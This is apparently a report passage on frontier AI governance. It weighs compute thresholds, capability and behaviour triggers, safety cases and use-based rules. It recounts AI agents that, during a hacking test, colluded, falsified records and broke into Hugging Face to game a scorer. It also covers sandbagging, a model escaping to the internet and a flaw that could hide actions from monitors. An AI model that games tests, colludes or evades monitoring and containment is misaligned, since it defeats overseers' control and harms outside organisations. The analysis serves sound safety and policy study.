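In effect, California requires large developers to write their own triggers and follow them. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic's February revision, which weakened the promise to pause, would be lawful under those rules.

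In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) prefer to define frontier AI by capability rather than by a fixed compute threshold. Where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests before release and capability thresholds set in advance. But fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. Most governments therefore could not yet enforce capability triggers by themselves.

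### Why compute stands in for capability

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and a regulator can check the estimate against records of chips and spending. Compute is also expensive, so most small developers fall below a high threshold.

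The estimate is simple. A model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for most language models

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the Californian one.

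Sara Hooker objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B (2024) outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B (2023). By the formula, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, roughly five times as much.

Better methods lower the compute that a given ability requires. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for 32 months, an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss it. Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning for longer during use. A small model trained on biological data may be dangerous in one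 field, so a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a compute threshold for such models a thousand times lower than the general one.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and think it should not decide by itself which safeguards a model needs. The European law comes close to following this advice, because the Commission can add a model that the threshold misses. Hooker's objections are much stronger against a law without such a correction.

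#### Perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed shared safety standards with limits on capability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its model passed each limit. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

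Perplexity is closer to capability than compute is, because it measures the result of training rather than the resources used. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. And because perplexity is a general measure of prediction, it doesn't show whether a model can make a weapon or break into a bank.

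The same day, Amodei made his own proposal for legislation that would prevent companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they meet corresponding safety standards, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. This would restore by law much of what Anthropic had given up as a voluntary promise, and it fits the company's argument that pausing works only if rivals have to pause too. Some critics consider the proposal too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

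### When tests stop being informative

An easy test stops being useful once models pass it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as good as the hardest question requires, but not how much better it is, or whether its successor is better. OpenAI was also concerned that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

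Karnofsky anticipated this problem and proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run within about a year. If a model passed them, he thought, its developer should assume it might well have the dangerous ability. The proposal is sensible, but these tests can be as slow as the laboratory trial, so developers often have to rely on expert judgement instead, as OpenAI partly did with Astra.

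Tests can also miss an ability altogether. OpenAI's framework accounts for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's true abilities. But the developer has to suspect sandbagging first, which proved difficult in AISI's audit game. A model may also seem more capable than it is because it has memorised similar problems. Overestimating a model leads to unnecessary precautions, but when the danger is a catastrophe, that is usually better than underestimating it.

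### Who can move the line?

A company that writes its own thresholds can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

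Revising a framework can strengthen it. Much of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when nobody had run hundreds of AI agents at once, and the changes it announced in August added monitoring and extended controls to more of the training process. A company that could never change its thresholds would be stuck with its early mistakes. But a change is easier to trust if the company makes it before it knows its next model's test results. Anthropic and OpenAI both made important changes when competition was intense and their models were near or past the thresholds.

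Shared thresholds would remove one reason to loosen the rules, since no company would fall behind its competitors by keeping to them. Song and colleagues suggest that even competitors may find it in their interest to share carefully defined risk thresholds. Somebody would still have to enforce them, and OpenAI's November proposal leaves open who would do so.

### Gross and net capability in AI tests

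Most AI tests include little or no opposition, so they measure gross capability or something close to it. A test that asks a model questions about viruses doesn't include the police, customs officers or doctors who could stop an attack or limit its harm, and a test in which a model attacks a practice network usually doesn't include staff who notice and respond.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is partly an exception, because it concerns well-defended targets. Astra had to overcome the protections built into a modern browser and operating system. But these defences were fixed in advance, and nobody was watching them. In a real attack, engineers could disconnect the machine or repair the flaw.

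Developers have a good reason to test gross capability: it is a property of the model, while net capability can change overnight. OpenAI was reporting the two flaws Astra found in the new test to the software's maintainers. Once they fix the flaws, attacks that use them will fail on every updated computer, although Astra will be as skilled as before. A developer would have to keep reassessing a threshold for net capability, and the same model might exceed it against a small hospital but not against a large bank.

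However, a gross measure can be wrong in either direction. For example, it may lead a developer to restrict a model that defenders could easily handle. Karnofsky tries to prevent this through his choice of tripwires. He suggests that if a model were very good at fraud, early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection before the losses became enormous, so fraud would make a poor tripwire. He forecasts net capability once, when setting the threshold, and testers then measure gross capability. The forecast could be wrong, but he has at least stated what opposition he expects.

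A test against strong defences can also falsely reassure people with weak ones. A model that fails to break into a hardened browser may still be able to disable the computers at a clinic that runs ten-year-old software, just as a force too weak to take Quemoy might easily take an undefended island nearby.

When a model reaches a trigger for hacking ability, the company's response affects what attackers can do. OpenAI planned to give defenders access to Astra's advanced abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers used them. Withholding the model from everyone would give attackers less help, but it would also leave more flaws that they could exploit with other models.

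## Does a capability trigger cover misuse, misalignment and accidents alike?

Supporters of capability triggers can argue that a developer doesn't need to know whether its next model is most likely to do harm because a criminal directs it, because it pursues an end that nobody intended, or because somebody sets it up badly. A model that cannot break into a well-defended network cannot do so in any of these cases. If grave harm by every route requires a capable system, one trigger covers all three dangers, and people who disagree about which is most likely can still agree on the trigger.

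This hedging argument has the same form as Crowe's advice that Britain need not decide whether German expansion was planned.

### What the hedge is worth

Suppose a new model has a 4% chance of causing a disaster that would cost 1,000, so the expected loss is 40. The developer has no idea how this risk divides between misuse, misalignment and accidents. A shared precaution, such as closely monitoring everything the model does, costs 10 and halves the expected loss from each. A specific precaution also costs 10, but it prevents 90% of the expected loss from one of the three and none from the other two.

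| Choice | Average loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared precaution | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| All three specific precautions | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| One specific precaution, chosen at random | 12 | 10 | 2 |

With these invented numbers, the shared precaution is the best choice, and it is worth 10 however the danger is divided. But if the developer learned that misuse made up more than about 56% of the danger, the precaution against misuse alone would be better. The shared precaution is therefore most valuable to a developer who knows little about how the danger is divided.

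The result also depends on the same precaution working against all three dangers, which doesn't follow from one test triggering precautions against them all. If the developer limits who may use the model, and this halves only the loss from misuse, the average saving is less than 7 for a cost of 10.

### Is misuse worth separating from misalignment?

The argument is more attractive to anyone who doubts that the routes are separate. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that once AI systems are agents, people will misuse them by telling them to carry out tasks on their own. After that instruction, an agent sent by a terrorist and an agent acting unprompted may take exactly the same steps.

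Ngo thought that the technical defences overlap too. Monitoring users takes much the same tools as monitoring models. Detecting a model that will later act against its developers is similar to detecting a back door, a hidden input that lets an outsider change the model's behaviour. A coded message that one AI system uses to get another to misbehave is similar to a jailbreak, a request that a person words to get past a model's training.

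Ngo thought the more important question for governance was who has the system. Someone who fears that terrorists will make biological weapons may want to stop companies publishing powerful models, while someone worried about a state's weapons programme may want them published, because the state will have such models anyway and publication could help defenders. A misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas is also a very different problem from one that a major army uses everywhere. Ngo suggested planning against "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Planners would usually not ask whether the humans or the machines are in charge.

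His argument supports a single trigger less than it first seems to. Planners may not need to know whose intention lies behind an attack, but if the right response to a capability depends on who has it, they can't decide how to respond from a threshold that measures only the model.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Google DeepMind researchers, separates the categories because they call for different precautions. It sorts them by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, so the developer tries to block access to dangerous abilities. In misalignment it is the AI system, so the developer tries to train it better and, in case that fails, treats it like an untrusted employee. Mistakes, the paper's term for most of what counts here as accidents, involve no adversary. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harm that arises from how many people, organisations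 or systems affect one another when no single one is at fault.

They accept that the categories overlap. A misaligned system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. Their precautions against both misuse and misalignment include monitoring and access limits, as Ngo would expect. The difference is clearest in training, since making a model more obedient reduces the danger of misalignment but not of misuse.

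### Accidents at modest capability

The hedging argument is weakest for accidents, because a serious accident depends more on what a system controls than on how capable it is. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes after technicians failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers. No capability test would have flagged that software. A mediocre AI model controlling a power grid could do serious damage, for instance by overloading a transmission line that needed maintenance.

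Greater capability can make accidents rarer. Google DeepMind's researchers list greater capability among their remedies for mistakes, along with keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically and releasing it in stages. A rule that becomes stricter only as models improve would place the fewest restrictions on the least capable models, which may be the most prone to mistakes.

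The same researchers nevertheless leave mistakes out of their plan. Ordinary safety engineering already makes it extremely unlikely that a human mistake will severely harm humanity, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. If they are right, capability triggers may miss many accidents like Knight Capital's while missing few catastrophes.

### Safeguards that work against only one danger

The table shows how much some common safeguards help with each danger. The middle column covers a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it, before any customer has used it.

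| Safeguard | Misuse by customers or thieves | Misalignment inside the developer | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on which customers may use the model | Yes | No | Little |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes, unless someone tricks the model | Little, since nobody has made a harmful request | Little |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Yes | Only if the model tries to copy itself | No |
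| Monitoring of the model's actions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone can step in quickly enough |
| Isolation from the internet | Not for customers who need access | Yes | Yes |

A company could respond to a capability trigger with the first three safeguards and still have very little protection against its own model. Companies designed many triggers around public release, when misuse becomes possible, but a misaligned model can do harm as soon as it has tools.

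### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The break-in began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the most its models could do. Capability triggers rely on capability tests like this one.

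OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, at least some of which were impossible. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could fetch software from a shared server. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders on the server that other agents could see, and it put a request for help in a folder's name.

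METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, assigned one another work and found ways to falsify parts of their own records. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets, and then got the servers to run their code. About 700 agents took part. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

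#### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to pass the test. Each task hid a secret code that they had to submit to prove they had broken in. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking in, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and reject any code obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

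OpenAI gives more weight to the search for ready-made solutions. METR's figures are consistent with this, since 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' work. An AI model sorted these motives and METR did not have time to inspect the results in detail, so there is little reason to trust the exact numbers. But OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score. The check they expected did not exist, and they could have passed by submitting the codes.

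#### Which label fits?

The attack was not misuse, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the company could not know this at first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible, and its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

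This could fairly be called an accident, because OpenAI had unintentionally set impossible tasks and had left a way out through the shared server. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents broke in on purpose, and many recognised that this was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Most carried on, including one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

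Misalignment is the best single label, and OpenAI also calls the behaviour misaligned. OpenAI did give the agents the aim of passing, but it did not intend the means they used. The attack also depended on cooperation, which makes it partly a structural risk in Google DeepMind's sense. METR found that the group achieved things its members probably could not have achieved alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A test of a single agent would have understated what 1,200 agents could do together.

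The label matters to OpenAI because it affects the remedy. Repairing the tasks and the server deals with the accident, but the misalignment came from training, which OpenAI found had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to it, copied it and earned a reward. The label mattered less to Hugging Face, which needed better-protected servers whatever the agents' motives were, and OpenAI expects criminals to use similar groups of agents deliberately.

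A trigger tied to public release could not have prevented the attack, because the agents responsible for most of it ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few employees used. The test also ran without the safeguards OpenAI already had for its commercial products. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that these safeguards, which consist of instructions and software, could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

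#### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. These cases are closer to accidents than OpenAI's is, because a model that believed its testers when they said it was in a simulation had no reason to think it was harming anyone. But Mythos 5 also kept attacking in AISI's reruns after learning that its target was a real person, so misconfiguration may not fully explain the break-ins.

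### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym on 20 July, when it found evidence linking its agents to the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. The two-week training pause in August and the revision of OpenAI's framework both had mixed causes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the revision with both the breach and Astra's approach to the Critical threshold.

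The September pause was more clearly a response to behaviour. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI was reacting to what its agents had done, and no model had just crossed a capability threshold.

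According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between machines and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training on 1 October. Although a model's behaviour had prompted the pause, OpenAI ended it by improving containment. That took 11 days, whereas changing a model's disposition, and showing that it had changed, would probably have taken much longer.

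The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows most clearly that capability levels were not enough. GPT-6 Astra was released despite its Critical rating. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A rule based only on capability levels could not have separated the two models, because there was no level above Critical.

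### What behaviour triggers add

A behaviour trigger requires action once a system has behaved in a stated way, for example by escaping from an isolated network. It can separate a reckless model from an equally capable but careful one, and it can reveal a danger that the capability tests missed. The behaviour also provides the evidence needed to justify an expensive precaution such as stopping all frontier training, much as a failed inspection could justify the small country's calling up its reserves.

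The trigger can also lead to an investigation rather than a halt. The Decoder reports METR's proposal that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would ask what "motives" led to the misbehaviour and how training or working conditions produced them. An inquiry is much less disruptive than a pause, so a company can reasonably open one on much weaker evidence.

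#### When the warning comes too late

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared server. It took the server offline, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's findings as showing that it missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

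The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the attack came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. A behaviour trigger could have helped in June if OpenAI had promised to stop any run in which agents escaped their limits. Without such a promise, the people on call had to decide whether an odd-looking alarm justified stopping an expensive test already under way.

OpenAI later replayed the records of the attack through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what the attack looked like, so the September escape, which was new, is better evidence. The system flagged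 that escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

Monitoring can also fail. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed a flaw they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

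Even a quick response comes too late if the first bad act is the catastrophe. If a reckless model makes 49 minor escapes for every disastrous one, in random order, the first incident will be minor 98% of the time, and a developer that stops at once will usually avoid the disaster. OpenAI's agents fit this pattern fairly well, since they had left traces for weeks. But a model that waited until it was sure of success would give no such warning, and neither would a terrorist using an otherwise well-behaved model, so a capability trigger is most needed in these cases.

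Behaviour triggers also give developers a reason not to look closely for incidents, because a company that finds none never has to pause. METR had a related worry during its investigation, that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledged that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Requiring companies to monitor their models and report incidents, whether or not they also had to stop, would weaken the incentive not to look.

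#### How the rules count dispositions

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists a model's propensities alongside its capabilities as sources of risk. These propensities include disregard for the law, resistance to having its goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems, which describes the July attack well. But the code requires developers to define their risk levels by capabilities, while including propensities is optional. The code also has a mild behaviour trigger, since a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

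Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI considers a model's disposition mainly after the model has crossed a capability threshold, when evidence of good behaviour can count as one of the safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

A company also has to decide which behaviours should trigger a halt. On 29 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, and made faithfulness to human intent the document's foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully live up to the new version. A rule that halted a model after any departure from the Model Spec would therefore stop all of them. A workable behaviour trigger has to name a few serious acts, such as escaping from isolation or disabling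 a monitor.

### "It cannot" and "it will not"

A developer can defend a model by arguing that it cannot do grave harm or that it would not. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call the first an inability argument and the second a trustworthiness argument. They develop both as parts of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

To make an inability argument, a team first lists the strategies that users or AI systems could follow to cause a catastrophe. It then designs harmless tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. Finally, it trains the model on the tasks and shows that it still fails. The hedging argument is strongest here, because the same failures are evidence against both a terrorist using the model and a misaligned model being able to carry out the strategies. This method may still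 miss accidents, since the team looks only for deliberate strategies.

Once a model reaches a capability trigger, its developer can no longer rely on the inability argument. The developer can then try what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which is that the system could not cause a catastrophe given the restrictions around it. This is a claim about net capability. Like a planner following the capabilities rule, the developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model will try their best to cause a disaster.

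OpenAI was relying on restrictions of this kind in July, and they failed partly because the agents could cooperate. Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer examine each part of a system separately and then look for ways the parts could cause harm together. In a thorough review of the parts together, the developer might have asked what agents could do with a server they could all write to.

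The trustworthiness argument needs far more evidence. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period in which a system is used. If the system performs a million tasks in that time, the chance of catastrophe must be no more than about one in a billion per task. It takes about 3,000 passes to support a rate of one in 1,000, so a developer would need about three billion passes to support a rate of one in a billion. Testing alone can't provide that assurance. Clymer and colleagues consider other evidence, such as proof that a model is not waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, but they think this will probably require fundamental advances in research.

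OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access and relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. Once employees and customers use the models, it relies more on alignment and on controls on the wider system, because a fully isolated model would be of little use to them.

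## Should rules attach to what a model can do or to how it is used?

Some critics of capability triggers want the law to regulate how people use models, not the models themselves. Under a use-based rule, a hospital that lets a model choose treatments has duties that a novelist who uses the same model to write dialogue does not. The argument for capability-based rules is that some harm happens before anyone uses the model in a way a regulator could see.

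### The case for regulating use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for use-based rules in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They begin with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. Such an email might say that a project is due and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. So a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails.

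Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary biology, so a model that could never help him would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. They cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

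If the harm depends on facts the model doesn't have, the main defences should be where the attack would be carried out. For phishing, these are email filters and browsers that block malicious sites. For biological weapons, they include checks on people who order dangerous materials. Such defences also work against attackers who don't use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that most high-risk industries already have rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. They also oppose giving models more context, such as a user's search history, because this would create new ways to steal private data.

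Rules on models also burden people who pose no danger. A biologist with a harmless question may get a refusal. If governments banned the publication of powerful models, only the staff of a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. Relying on so few models would also spread the same flaws to many products.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that restricting releases puts the burden on the companies that make tools rather than on the people who misuse them. They also think restrictions gain little time, because published models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Their historical example is encryption, which online banking now depends on. The American government once tried to restrict it because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of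 a programmer who had released encryption software.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context is right for a single email but weaker for a whole account. A company that runs its own model can look at hundreds of requests from one customer, and they agree that finding misuse this way is far easier than building safety into the model. They also make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider safety work on models useless, so they differ from him mostly in emphasis, at least on misuse.

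### Newsom's veto

The use-based argument had its most prominent political success in California, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage.

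In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This objection is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

Another of Newsom's main objections was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This objection does not support use-based rules, because the remedy would be to test small models for dangerous abilities too, which is a capability-based rule that covers more models.

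Newsom also rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 but weaker requirements. He therefore cannot have been firmly opposed to every law that singles out models by size, and his objection to SB 1047 seems to have been partly about how strict its requirements were.

### Harm before anyone declares a use

An early statement of the capability-based position is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They describe three problems:

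- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer has not predicted or detected.
- **Deployment safety.** Preventing a released model from causing harm is a continuing struggle, and the developer may not know everything it has to prevent.
- **Proliferation.** Models can spread quickly, including to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can control.

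These problems are worse in combination. If a developer releases a model without noticing that it can design a new kind of attack, criminals may have that ability before legislators have considered a rule about its use. Anderljung and his co-authors therefore want regulation to begin while a model is still in development.

A use-based rule does little when someone has stolen a model or when the model misbehaves inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents were not serving customers when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a system would have to prove itself in minor work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, they expected its owners to shut it down and redesign it. That is a reasonable account of how organisations adopt technology, but the July attack happened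 during testing, when developers are supposed to find such faults.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a more recent argument against relying on use-based rules, though they do not favour model-based rules either. They point out that a tendency to deceive people would arise in training and that users would have little ability to detect it. Users might even be the victims, and it makes little sense to hold a customer responsible for preventing an AI system from blackmailing him.

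Malicious users are a further difficulty because they can claim a harmless purpose as easily as a hostile state can promise peace, so the claim reveals almost nothing about them. Laws against fraud have the same weakness and still deter some people, but deterrence works poorly against someone who expects to die in his own attack.

Developers are also easier to supervise because there are few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. An agency able to carry out 100 inspections a year could visit each of ten developers ten times, but if it had to inspect a million businesses that use AI, it would reach only one in 10,000. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, records that supporters of frontier regulation similarly argued that governments could deal with a handful of models and leave most AI companies alone. Critics replied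 that this would centralise power and concentrate attention on speculative dangers.

### One model in two jobs

Suppose a shop uses a model that is very good at hacking for two jobs. As a customer-service assistant, it answers questions about deliveries and can look up orders but not change them. As an agent in the shop's IT department, it runs code, changes settings and has passwords for the whole network. The assistant's worst likely mistake is to promise a refund that the shop does not owe. The agent could delete every order, or break into a supplier's computers because that seemed the quickest way to finish a task.

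The table compares a capability-based rule with two kinds of use-based rule, one that lists sensitive sectors and one that depends on what access the system has.

| Rule | Assistant | Agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based, by sector | The shop tells customers that they are talking to an AI system | Few duties, since running a shop's computers is not a sensitive sector | The agent's access; theft of the model; misbehaviour before release |
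| Use-based, by access | Few duties | The shop limits permissions, keeps records and has a person approve risky changes | Theft; misbehaviour before release; users who ignore the rule |
| Capability-based | The developer tests the model and adds safeguards before release | The same tests and safeguards | How much access the shop gives; mistakes by less capable models |

The rule based on access suits the two jobs best. It resembles the framework of Khoo and colleagues, which sets controls according to what the whole system can do. An agent that can manage computers or execute code needs stricter controls than one that can only hold a conversation. But the shop still depends on the developer's work because it cannot test for a hidden tendency to attack outsiders, and the developer cannot control which passwords the shop hands out.

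Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend dividing responsibility according to who actually controls the model, its permissions and its applications. In this example, the developer would be responsible for the model's tendencies, and the shop for giving the agent more access than it needed.

Additions to a model can also make tests of the model itself less useful. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that rules based on a model's abilities work less well when its developer cannot find out what others will be able to do with it, when the developer cannot prevent the dangerous uses it does find, and when missing an ability would do more harm. According to the paper, such rules are likely to adapt in part, but governments will also need other kinds of rules.

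Capability thresholds also usually don't specify who may use a dangerous ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes this omission and proposes using the same thresholds to decide which users get access to which abilities. OpenAI already does something similar with Astra's hacking abilities.

### The European Union's two-part law

The EU's AI Act began as a use-based law. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes its four levels of risk. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring people's emotions at work or school. It treats others as high-risk, including helping to run critical infrastructure, choose job applicants, control borders or administer justice. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, register it in an EU database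 and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The company must show compliance again if the system changes substantially. For some of the remaining uses, companies only have to be open with the public, and for the rest they have no special duties.

General-purpose models don't fit easily into this scheme, because one model may have uses at every level. In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose systems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes a later proposal that singled out models that might pose "systemic risk". When the Act's compute threshold for this category was proposed, only a handful of models had passed it.

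The Act therefore regulates the shop's AI in two ways. If the model is above the threshold, its developer has duties regardless of how the shop uses it. The shop's own duties depend on the use. The assistant needs to tell customers that it is an AI, while the agent would probably not count as high-risk, no matter how many passwords it had. If the shop used the same model to choose between job applicants, that use would be high-risk, even if the model had no access to the network.

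Narayanan and Kapoor favour regulating use but doubt that lists like this are the right way to do it. Risk can vary more between tasks within a field than between fields. In hiring, for example, software might reject an applicant or just read the text of a scanned form.

The two parts of the law also need a clear boundary between a model and a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that without one, regulators may give duties to the wrong company, impose them twice or fail to enforce them. It proposes that "model" should mean only the trained parameters and the architecture. Companies use the word more loosely. For example, Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters that belong to the product. The boundary is especially hard to draw for agents, because different companies may supply the model, its tools and its memory.

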